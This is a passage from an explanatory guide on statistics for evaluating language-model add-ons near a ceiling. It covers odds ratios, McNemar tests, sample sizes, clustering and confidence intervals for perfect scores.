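Developers often want to know whether an add-on helps weak models more than strong ones. Statisticians call such a difference an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Near a ceiling, the answer can depend on the scale used to express the effect.

| | Without | With | Difference | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
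|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60% | 75% | +15 points | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Strong model | 95% | 98% | +3 points | 0.40 | 2.6 |

The add-on helps the weak model five times as much as the strong one when the effect is measured in percentage points, but it helps the strong model more when the effect is measured in odds. A company deciding where to install the add-on should probably use points, since the add-on would prevent 150 failures per 1,000 uses of the weak model, compared with 30 for the strong one. But the strong model's smaller gain in points is poor evidence that it makes less use of the instructions, because it had too few failures left to gain 15 points.

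The SkillAudit gains shrank steadily in points as the baseline rose, but they show no such steady decline as odds ratios. If the scores are treated as pass rates, the odds ratio is roughly 4 for the configuration with the lowest baseline, and roughly 6 and 3 for the two with baselines near 80%. Six configurations are too few to tell how the odds ratio varies with the baseline.

Some interactions do not depend on the scale. If an add-on raises one model's pass rate and lowers another's, the two effects have opposite signs on any scale that preserves the order of scores.

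### How one study checked for a ceiling

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a study of how well models do arithmetic in different languages. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each, 30,000 problems in all. Models did better in languages with more text on the web, and this advantage was smaller for larger models. This could mean that scale helps models with rarer languages, or that large models had little room left to improve in English. The second explanation was plausible because a quarter of the combinations of model and language scored above 90%.

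Their analysis used a *logistic mixed model*. The logistic part predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead of the pass rate itself. In simplified form,

ln[π / (1 − π)] = β₀ + β₁ · text + β₂ · size + β₃ · (text × size) + u(template) + u(language) + u(model) + …

where π is the probability that a given model solves a given problem. The β terms are *fixed effects*, which are the quantities of interest. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a large model can keep improving on this scale as its pass rate levels off.

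The u terms are *random effects*, which make the model "mixed". Each template gets its own adjustment for being easy or hard, and so does each language, model and family of related models. The analysis assumes that each kind of adjustment follows a normal distribution and estimates that distribution's width. Without these adjustments, the analysis would treat 20 versions of one problem as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

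The estimate for β₃ was −0.265. Both predictors are in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of model size is about a 3.6-fold increase in parameters. Adding one standard deviation of web text multiplies the odds of success by some factor, and that factor is 23% smaller for a model one standard deviation larger, since e^(−0.265) is about 0.77.

Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the strongest models to see how much of the original estimate came from the ceiling. The estimate was −0.205 when they kept only models scoring below 95% in English, and −0.188 when they kept only those below 90%, which left no combination of model and language above 90%. They concluded that the ceiling accounted for about a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest was real. Dropping every individual combination above 90% instead gave −0.245, but they warned that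 selecting combinations by their own scores biases the estimate.

The check is good, but it can't fully isolate the ceiling effect. Its strictest version kept only 20 of the 46 model configurations, and weaker models may differ from strong ones in other ways. Those differences could explain some of the change from −0.265 to −0.188.

The ceiling mattered even on the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, possibly because the highest achievable score was below 100%. Log-odds correct only for a ceiling at 100%. For example, if errors in a test make 2% of its problems impossible to pass, a model that improves from 98% to 99% on the sound problems goes from 96.0% to 97.0% overall. The odds ratio for this improvement is 2.0 on the sound problems but 1.3 on the whole test.

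The same kind of analysis suits a large add-on test. The fixed effects would be the add-on, the model and their interaction, with a random effect for each prompt because assertions about the same answer are related. The resulting odds ratio applies to a given prompt and is usually larger than the odds ratio calculated from overall pass rates. For example, if the bare model passes half of the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 99% of the time, an add-on that doubles the odds of passing on every prompt has an overall odds ratio of only 1.7.

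The medicines test is too small to give a useful odds ratio. With no failures in the arm with the file, the best-fitting odds ratio is infinite. An analyst can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that huge effects are unlikely, but with only two failures, that assumption would largely determine the result.

### What simulations show about standard tests

Psychologists have studied how ceilings affect the usual statistical tests, mostly for scores with many possible values. One dispute concerned an experiment by Schnall, who reported in 2008 that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference. Schnall replied that too many participants had given the maximum rating for a difference to show. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways but did not agree on how to test that explanation.

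This dispute led Šimkovic and Träuble to simulate the problem in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (2019). They gave two groups of 50 a fixed difference on an underlying scale, then moved both groups towards the end of the measured scale and recorded how often each test detected the difference. They ran each setting 10,000 times with six kinds of data. Most of the simulations used a floor, which is the mirror image of a ceiling.

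Every test found the difference less often as the scores bunched up. The t-test, which compares averages, often did worse than the alternatives. For several kinds of continuous scores, converting the scores to logarithms or log-odds before applying the t-test worked best. For whole-number scores from 0 to 7, like those from a prompt with seven pass-or-fail assertions, a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, did best. It found the difference up to 25 percentage points more often than the t-test on log-odds. A t-test that discards the highest and lowest scores did worst, finding the difference up to 50 percentage points less often than the rank test.

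Some simulations produced a worse outcome than a missed effect. The estimated difference shrank towards zero while its confidence interval narrowed, so a wrong estimate looked more precise. An equivalence test could then support the conclusion that the two groups were equal, even though the underlying difference had not changed.

Interactions were even harder to detect. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated experiments with two factors, as when a developer tests two models with and without an add-on. Almost every method missed interactions in which both effects had the same direction but different sizes, as they would if an add-on helped weak models more. With some kinds of data, the standard analysis also showed an interaction when there was none on the underlying scale.

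The best result came from fitting a model of the same form as the one that generated the data. Its estimate stayed correct near the ceiling and its interval widened, as it should. But researchers rarely know the right form, and when Šimkovic and Träuble fitted a different model to the same data, it overestimated the difference. Their analysis of the moral-judgement dispute suggested that the ceiling was unlikely to have hidden an effect as large as Schnall's original one.

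Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, proposed a correction for t-tests. It assumes that the true scores follow a normal distribution whose top the test has cut off. If 20% of a group has the maximum score, for example, the ceiling must be 0.84 standard deviations above the group's true average. The method removes the maximum scores, calculates the average M and standard deviation s of the rest, and works back to the full distribution. With b for the height of the ceiling in standard deviations, φ for the normal density, Φ for the share of the distribution below a given point, and λ = φ(b)/Φ(b),

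corrected variance = s² / (1 − bλ − λ²)

corrected average = M + λ · corrected standard deviation.

The correction worked well in simulations. In one setting, two groups of 200 had the same true average, but one group's scores were 1.5 times as spread out, and 20% of the other group was at the ceiling. An ordinary t-test on the recorded scores found a false difference 33% of the time. Deleting the maximum scores raised that rate to 93%, while the correction kept it below 3%. The correction did less well when the true scores were not normally distributed.

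This correction does not work for pass-or-fail data. Every pass is a maximum score, so removing the maximum scores leaves only failures, all scored zero. Scoring the medicines test by prompt, from 0 to 5, doesn't help because every prompt in the arm with the file has the maximum score, so removing those scores leaves no data for that arm. Converting each result to log-odds fails too, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.

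The warnings still apply. Deleting prompts from an arm because that arm passed them all would distort the comparison, and a narrow interval near the ceiling is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend models designed for discrete data, such as logistic models, and Liu and Wang urge researchers to report the share of scores at the ceiling.

### What to report

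A reader can calculate every measure in this section from the number of failures and the number of attempts in each arm, so those counts matter most. The pass rates, the difference and one relative measure make them easier to interpret. For the add-on tested on 1,000 prompts, with one run per arm, the report could look like this:

| | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without the add-on | 98.0% (20 failures in 1,000) | 96.9% to 98.7% |
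| Pass rate with the add-on | 99.0% (10 failures in 1,000) | 98.2% to 99.5% |
| Difference | +1.0 point | −0.1 to +2.1 points |
| Failure ratio | 0.50 | 0.24 to 1.06 |

The intervals for the difference and the ratio treat the arms as independent. The failure ratio is usually the best relative measure near a ceiling because it is easy to explain, but the odds ratio is better for comparing models with very different baselines. The number of uses per failure avoided is awkward here because, although its best estimate is 100, the data are consistent with anything from one failure avoided in 48 uses to one extra failure in about 1,550.

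The confidence interval matters most when the relative effect looks largest. In the medicines test, the file removed every failure, giving a ratio of zero. If the failures were independent, the 95% interval for that ratio would run from 0 to about 5, so the data would also be compatible with a file that made failures several times more common.

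## How many items a paired comparison needs

The add-on cut failures from 20 to 10 in 1,000 prompts. The interval of −0.1 to +2.1 points for that improvement treats the two arms as independent, although both were tested on the same prompts. If the 10 remaining failures were all among the original 20, the add-on fixed 10 prompts and broke none, and a paired analysis gives an interval of +0.4 to +1.6 points. The paired interval is narrower because it takes into account which prompts failed in each arm as well as how many.

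Sorting the items by both outcomes gives a two-by-two table. This one comes from an invented test with a baseline of 95%:

| | Passes with the add-on | Fails with the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without it | 940 | 10 (broken) |
| Fails without it | 30 (repaired) | 20 |

The pass rate rises from 95% to 97% because the add-on repairs 30 of the 1,000 items and breaks 10, a net gain of 20. The other 960 items have the same result in both arms, so only the 40 discordant items help determine which arm is better.

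Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such tables in 1947. If the add-on makes no difference, each discordant item is as likely to be a repair as a breakage, and the test checks whether the split is too lopsided for chance. In large samples with no real effect, the quantity

(repaired − broken)² / (repaired + broken)

exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Here it is 20²/40 = 10, for a p-value of about 0.002. The same two pass rates could have come from 50 repairs and 30 breakages, which would give 5 and a p-value of 0.025, or from 20 repairs and no breakages, which would give 20 and a p-value below 0.0001. A reader who sees only the pass rates can't tell these cases apart, so a developer should publish both counts. When there are only a few discordant items, an exact version of the test is safer, though it needs more pairs for the same power, as *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs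 data* found.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided form of the test to check whether compressed versions of a model had lost accuracy. They showed that removing the items on which both versions agree leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged. In the example above, deleting the 960 concordant items would raise the difference from 2 points to 50 and leave the test statistic at 10. Those items are still needed to estimate the pass rates. A developer also can't know in advance which items will be concordant, but can choose items the model is likely to fail.

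### From variance to the number of items

Let b be the share of items that the add-on repairs and c the share that it breaks. Score each item +1 for a repair, −1 for a breakage and 0 if the arms agree. The average score is b − c, which is the difference in pass rates. The average squared score is b + c, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

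variance per item = b + c − (b − c)².

With N independent items, the standard error of the difference is √(variance/N). For significance at the 5% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 × √(variance/N) and solving for N gives

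N = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Kübler and colleagues tested only for losses, which lowers the constant from 7.85 to 6.18. An add-on can help or harm, so the two-sided constant, 7.85, is usually the right one.

The table applies the formula to an add-on that halves the failure rate. It gives the number of items for two assumptions about which items fail:

| Failure rate without → with | Gain | Items needed if nothing breaks | Items needed if outcomes are independent |
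|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 25% | 25 points | 24 | 55 |
| 10% → 5% | 5 points | 149 | 432 |
| 5% → 2.5% | 2.5 points | 306 | 903 |
| 2% → 1% | 1 point | 777 | 2,315 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 0.5 points | 1,562 | 4,670 |

If the add-on causes no new failures, the test needs enough items for the add-on to fix about eight of them. An add-on that halves a 1% failure rate fixes one item in 200, so eight fixes require nearly 1,600 items. The large-sample formula is only approximate with so few discordant items, but it is reasonably accurate here. With 777 items and a failure rate that falls from 2% to 1%, the exact test has about 79% power.

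Independence means that an item that failed without the add-on is no more likely than any other to fail with it. The add-on then appears to break some items even as it improves the pass rate. At the lowest failure rates, the test needs about 70 discordant items, roughly 47 repairs and 23 breakages. Pairing doesn't help in this case, because the variance is the same as if each arm had its own set of N items.

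Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how failures arise. If the bare model always fails the same 5% of items and the add-on permanently fixes half of them, no item passes without the add-on and fails with it. If every item has a 5% chance of failing without the add-on and a 2.5% chance with it, the outcomes are independent, and the "broken" items are ones that happened to fail only with the add-on. Add-ons can also cause new failures, as some skill files seem to have done in SkillAudit, so a plan that assumes no broken items is optimistic.

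The medicines test is far too small by either standard. At a baseline of 95%, a test would need about 149 independent items to have 80% power to detect the effect of even a file that removed every failure. If the 40 assertions in the medicines test were independent and the file caused no new failures, the minimum detectable effect would be about 16 points, more than three times the 5 points of headroom.

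Some planners use a slightly longer formula:

N = [1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

The longer formula matters only for large effects. If the add-on causes no new failures, it raises the requirement from 24 items to 29 at a failure rate of 50%, but only from 1,562 to 1,567 at 1%. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of screening for cancer patients in Nairobi, used this formula to plan its sample. It set b + c equal to the sum of the two tools' miss rates, which assumes that the tools never miss the same patient and so gives the highest possible discordance. Near the ceiling, this assumption requires only slightly more items than independence does, because two small sets of failures rarely overlap by chance. For a failure rate that falls from 5% to 2.5%, the shorter formula gives 934 items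 with no overlap and 903 with independent outcomes.

### Less noise, but even less to find

Detecting a gain of a fixed size doesn't take more items near the ceiling, where scores vary less. If the add-on causes no new failures, detecting a 3-point gain takes 254 items at any baseline that leaves room for it. If outcomes with and without the add-on are independent, the number falls as the baseline rises, from 4,353 items at a baseline of 50% to 1,353 at 90% and 585 at 95%.

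A 3-point gain is impossible once the baseline exceeds 97%. At a baseline of 99%, a perfect add-on gains 1 point, and one that halves the failures gains half a point. When the baseline failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, the gain from halving it shrinks by a factor of 10, but the standard deviation per item shrinks by a factor of only about 3 if the add-on causes no new failures. The noise is therefore about 3.2 times as large relative to the gain, and the number of items needed grows with the square of that ratio, from 149 to 1,562. Near the ceiling, each halving of the baseline failure rate roughly doubles the number of items needed to detect the same proportional improvement.

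A high baseline limits how much an add-on can help far more than how much it can harm. At a baseline of 98%, no add-on can raise accuracy by 5 points, but 149 items are enough to detect one that breaks 5% of items and repairs none. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) tested whether models answer questions about video better with a transcript of the soundtrack. On 200 questions about violent scenes, appending the transcript after the question lowered accuracy from 91% to 81%. It repaired 2 answers and broke 22, which gives a test statistic of 16.7. Placing the same text before the question left accuracy at 91%. The test was too small to show a plausible gain, but easily large enough to detect the harm from a badly placed transcript.

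### Repeated runs

Miller gives a more general formula for paired comparisons, which also covers partial credit and repeated runs. Each item has an expected score in each arm, the average over endlessly many runs. Let ω² be the variance, across items, of the difference between those two expected scores. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the average variance between runs of the same item in arms A and B, K_A and K_B the number of runs per item, and δ the difference to detect. At 80% power and the 5% level,

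N = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

For pass-or-fail items with one run per arm, the sum in brackets equals b + c − (b − c)², so this formula agrees with the one above. Repeated runs shrink the two σ² terms but leave ω² unchanged. In Miller's example of 198 questions, going from one run to ten in each arm lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Miller also works an example with ω² = 1/9 and no variation between runs. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The value 1/9 is a slip, though it doesn't affect the formula. He derives 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but those assumptions give 1/12, and about 727 questions.

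Neither number applies to a test near its ceiling. A thousand items are more than enough to detect a 3-point gain from a baseline of 95%, even if outcomes with and without the add-on are independent, but too few to detect a halving of a 1% failure rate, even if the add-on causes no new failures.

### How often do two arms disagree?

These formulas require a developer to guess the variance before running the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on millions of graded answers. Wang compared every pair of models on a range of tests, including SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) and MATH500 (about 1,000 answers per question). With one run per question, the paired variance was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate of one of the models. If the two models' outcomes were independent and their pass rates similar, the variance would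 be about twice that.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose that both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and that u varies across questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. On a given question, each model's outcome has variance u(1 − u), so the difference has variance 2u(1 − u). Averaged over u, this equals exactly p(1 − p). Exceptions include multiple-choice tests on which models score near chance, where the variance is closer to the independent case.

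For an add-on that halves failures, Wang's rule, with the baseline as p, gives about 600 items at a failure rate of 5%, 1,540 at 2% and 3,110 at 1%. These figures fall between the two columns of the earlier table. They may be somewhat high for a test near its ceiling. Wang found that stronger models tend to divide questions more sharply into ones they nearly always pass and ones they nearly always fail, which reduces variation between runs.

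Wang's rule describes pairs of separate models. A system prompt or a short skill file changes the model much less than swapping it for another one, so the arms might be expected to disagree less often. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, published counts that show how much this can matter. They come from the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions:

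| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | Questions on which they disagree | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo | 1.73 points | 3% | 778 |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 1.88 points | 26% | 5,787 |

The gaps are almost the same size, but the second pair needs seven times as many questions. The models in that pair disagree about as often as Wang's rule predicts for models that score about 63%. The models in the first pair, which have related names and apparently a common origin, disagree far less than the rule predicts.

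A light add-on won't always do this well. In Wang's explanation, the two models have the same chance of answering each question correctly, so all of the variance comes from randomness in individual runs. An add-on can't make the models any more alike than that, so with one randomly sampled answer per item, even an add-on that changes nothing will produce discordant pairs at about the rate Wang's rule gives. A light add-on has a clear advantage only if the model answers much the same way each time, or if the developer averages over several runs. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to the choice of questions was only about a sixth of that due to variation between runs, so averaging over runs could remove most of the noise.

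Compression is another light change, and compressed models disagree with their originals more often than their scores suggest. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it on the same test. The median disagreement rate was 12%, and a quarter of the comparisons were above 22%. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different items right in 128 of those. Kübler and colleagues give a typical disagreement rate of about 10% for models that score around 50%, which makes the paired variance a fifth of what it would be if the outcomes were independent.

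Singh also found that the number of items needed depends more on how often the two models disagree than on how hard the test is. Showing that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original typically takes 749 items on GPQA, a very hard science test, and 2,164 on the easier MMLU, because the two versions disagree on about 5% of GPQA items and 14% of MMLU items. These figures are for an equivalence test, which uses a different formula, but the required number depends on disagreement in the same way.

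### When tests are too small for the gaps they report

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests on which the best systems were approaching the maximum score. One of its tests, SST-2, had 1,821 items and a top score of 97.2%. They estimated that a new system would have to gain 1.02 points, eliminating more than a third of the remaining failures, for the comparison to have 80% power. The average claimed improvement in published papers was 0.57 points. QNLI had a higher top score, 97.5%, but three times as many items. The gain needed there was 0.55 points, and the average claimed improvement was 1.31 points.

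Card and colleagues also warned that significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the effect. Near a ceiling, for example, an add-on that halves a 2% failure rate repairs two of 200 items on average. McNemar's large-sample test requires at least four repairs for significance, so any significant measured gain is at least twice the true gain.

Lin's video study shows that small tests can be unstable even far from the ceiling. On 200 questions, a new method of choosing frames corrected 22 answers and broke 15, a gain of 3.5 points in a test with a minimum detectable effect of 8.5 points. On all 900 questions, the gain was 1.2 points and not significant. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full set, and the new method scored lower than the baseline in 35.8% of them.

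Kotawala proposes a way to report this, the *resolution ratio*:

q = N / N*,

where N is the number of items in the test and N* is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at the 5% level. If q is below 1, the gap is unresolved. On an older leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models were unresolved, including every one with a gap of 2 points or less. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved despite the 12,032 questions.

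The standard is stricter than statistical significance. A q of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, and a result that only just reaches 0.05 has a q of about one half. For a single comparison, q therefore adds no information to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it expresses the shortfall in items. If we treat the assertions in the medicines test as independent, N* is 149 and q is 0.27, so the test had about a quarter of the items it needed. Because q depends on the observed gap, it is very unstable when that gap is small. In one comparison with 121 discordant items in one direction and 120 in the other, N* was 2.4 million. A developer planning a test should instead start from the smallest gain worth having.

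These counts assume that the items are independent. When Kotawala allowed for the grouping of MMLU-Pro questions into 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6. The number of questions needed to resolve one 6.6-point gap rose from about 430 to 13,621, because the better model's advantage was concentrated in certain subjects. Safety prompts written in batches about the same kind of danger could have the same problem.

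A planning mistake can also halve the calculated number of items. Kotawala describes a shortcut that multiplies a single-arm sample size by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the arms' outcomes. For pass rates of 60% and 65% and a correlation of 0.3, the single-arm figure is 736 and the shortcut gives 515 items, but the correct number is 1,028. The shortcut fails because the single-arm figure includes the variance of only one arm, and the variance of a difference depends on both. The correct sample size for two separate groups is about 1,470 items per group, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the right answer. A test with half the required items has about a 51% chance of detecting the effect.

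Planning tables can also list differences that could never occur. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items in twelve languages, publishes the smallest differences it can detect at the stricter 1% level, which are 6.6 points for two systems that disagree on 12% of items and 3.3 points for two that disagree on 3%. But systems that disagree on 3% of items can't differ by more than 3 points. The test is too small for such a pair, which would produce about 10 discordant items when about 12 are needed at that level. For a single language, with about 26 items, even systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points, which is also impossible.

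A pilot run can estimate the disagreement rate. Card and colleagues found that how often systems agreed on one part of a reading-comprehension test almost perfectly predicted how often they agreed on another part (a correlation of 0.99), but those were large sets of questions. If a pilot of 100 prompts near the ceiling produces 5 discordant pairs, the 95% interval for the true disagreement rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. That is a sevenfold range, and the required number of items varies almost in proportion to the rate. With a pilot that small, it is safer to plan as if the two systems' outcomes were independent.

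## Small sets of assertions

The planning formulas assume large samples, but a developer with two discordant pairs can work out the exact probabilities by hand. The exact form of McNemar's test treats each pair as a fair coin toss between a repair and a breakage, and gives the probability that the tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs did. With r repairs, a smaller number k of breakages and d = r + k,

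p = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, k)] / 2ᵈ,

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of d. The factor of 2 covers splits that are equally uneven in the other direction.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 tasks. A new method solves 8 tasks that the old one got wrong and fails 1 that the old one got right. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 0.039.

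If nothing breaks, the formula shrinks to 2/2ᵈ. Two repairs give 0.5, as in the medicines test, four give 0.125, five give 0.063 and six give 0.031. Six is therefore the smallest number of discordant pairs that can produce a significant result, and all six must point the same way. Each breakage raises the requirement by two repairs:

| Assertions broken | Repairs needed | p-value | Highest possible baseline on 40 assertions |
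|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 85% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 70% |

The last column follows because an add-on can repair only the assertions that the bare model fails. If the bare model fails fewer than six, no add-on can produce a significant improvement. At a baseline of 95%, a set needs 120 assertions for the bare model to fail six on average, and at 99% it needs 600. The large-sample version of the test is too lenient here, since it gives a significant result with only four repairs.

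Small tests often run into this limit. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human judges on sets of up to eight audio clips. Only 2 of 48 comparisons were significant under the exact test, and in both, all eight clips favoured the human judges. Some other comparisons missed the threshold even though all five discordant clips favoured the same judge. The paper sensibly attributes these results to too little data and does not take them as evidence that the judges perform equally well.

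A variant called *mid-p* counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the minimum number of pairs needed for significance from six to five. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends mid-p for pass-or-fail comparisons with 15 to 100 items. For the medicines test, mid-p gives a p-value of 0.25. A developer should choose between the two versions before seeing the results, because five repairs with no new failures are significant only with mid-p.

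Six pairs are also far too few to detect a typical effect reliably, because an add-on that fixes some failures usually causes others. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfair treatment, calculates that detecting a three-to-one split with 80% power takes about 30 discordant pairs. Its 50 refusal pairs would include that many only if 60% of them were discordant. The protocol labels any subset with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and reports an interval but no test.

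### Forty assertions on eight answers

The exact test also assumes that discordant pairs are independent, but assertions about the same answer usually aren't. If the model answers a question about a child's dose as if it were about an adult's, it may get the maximum dose, the time between doses and the overdose warning all wrong, and the test would then count one mistake as three independent failures.

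Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. For groups of m observations, with a correlation of ρ between members of the same group,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. The medicines test has five assertions per answer (m = 5), so if the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 40 assertions are as informative as about 13 independent ones. That number would be 40 if the correlation were zero, and 8 if assertions about the same answer always passed or failed together.

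*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked such predictions against real evaluation results. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics test in which each template generates many versions of a problem. One small model's results on versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. Its score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem had its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score in only 51% of the tests with ten templates.

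The correlation between software tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified was much lower, about 0.04. Grouping still had a noticeable effect with 20 tasks per project, as 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

For ten templates, the simple formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the increase on held-out questions was 3.5-fold. The test with 100 templates had drawn on much of a limited pool, which made its scores unusually stable. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction matched the observed increase almost perfectly.

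With many groups, an analyst can estimate the correlation from the test itself. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for this:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. It was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same questions in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. A factor of 3.05 means that DROP's questions are worth about a ninth as many independent ones.

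Eight prompts are too few for clustered standard errors. For the difference in the medicines test, the ordinary paired standard error is 3.4 points. The clustered standard error is 4.7 points if both repairs are on the same prompt but 3.1 if they are on different prompts, so clustering can make the result look more precise. Qiu found a similar weakness in a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation from separate pilot data raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. A developer with eight prompts should likewise take the correlation from a larger test of the same kind.

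When comparing results with and without the add-on, the correlation that matters is between changes in assertion results, not between passes. An instruction to mention emergency care might fix one assertion on each of several prompts, and those fixes would be nearly independent. An instruction to check the patient's age might fix all five assertions on one prompt and none elsewhere, so those fixes would be correlated.

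The safest simple approach is to count prompts instead of assertions. A prompt counts as one improvement no matter how many more of its assertions pass. If the two repairs in the medicines test are on different prompts, the p-value is still 0.5, and if they are on the same prompt, it is 1. A significant result would require at least six of the eight prompts to improve and none to get worse.

### Error bars at 100%

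When all 40 assertions pass, the usual error bar has zero width. Clustering the standard errors doesn't help, because every score equals the mean, so every product of deviations from the mean in the formula is zero.

A better approach is to ask which failure rates could plausibly have produced a perfect score. If the true failure rate is f and the assertions are independent, the probability of no failures in n assertions is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

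f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

The approximation, called the *rule of three*, gives 7.5% for 40 assertions, and the exact bound is 7.2%. The model with the file could therefore have a true failure rate of up to about 7%, higher than the 5% the bare model showed in the test.

That bound is optimistic because it treats the assertions as independent. If they are worth only 13 independent assertions, the bound rises to about 20%. A perfect score on eight prompts is compatible with up to 31% of prompts getting an answer that contains at least one failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 independent passes with no failures, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

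Several standard methods give a full interval for a pass rate. These are the 95% intervals for both arms, again treating the assertions as independent:

| Method | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 88.2% to 101.8% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.5% to 98.6% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 83.1% to 99.4% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.5% to 98.5% | 91.4% to 99.9% |

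The Wilson interval contains every true pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. It calculates the standard error from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed score is 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Both give an upper limit of 8.8% for the failure rate, higher than the 7.2% above, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability on each side.

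The Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, an assumption about how plausible each pass rate is before the test. This one treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the test, the pass rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

### Which intervals work in small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples. They drew 100 true pass rates, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

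Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. *Bootstrap* intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times, also contained it too rarely. This is expected near a ceiling, because resampling 40 passes can only produce 40 passes. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for a single pass rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true rate at least as often as it should, but was wider than necessary.

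In simulations with grouped questions, the usual intervals failed with and without Miller's correction, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all sizes. In paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian methods in the study had poor coverage when there were few questions. For these comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both pass rates and the correlation between the arms. They consider a simpler model that ignores the pairing a reasonable alternative.

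The Bayesian methods had an advantage in these simulations because most of the true pass rates came from the same uniform distribution that the methods assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual formula's.

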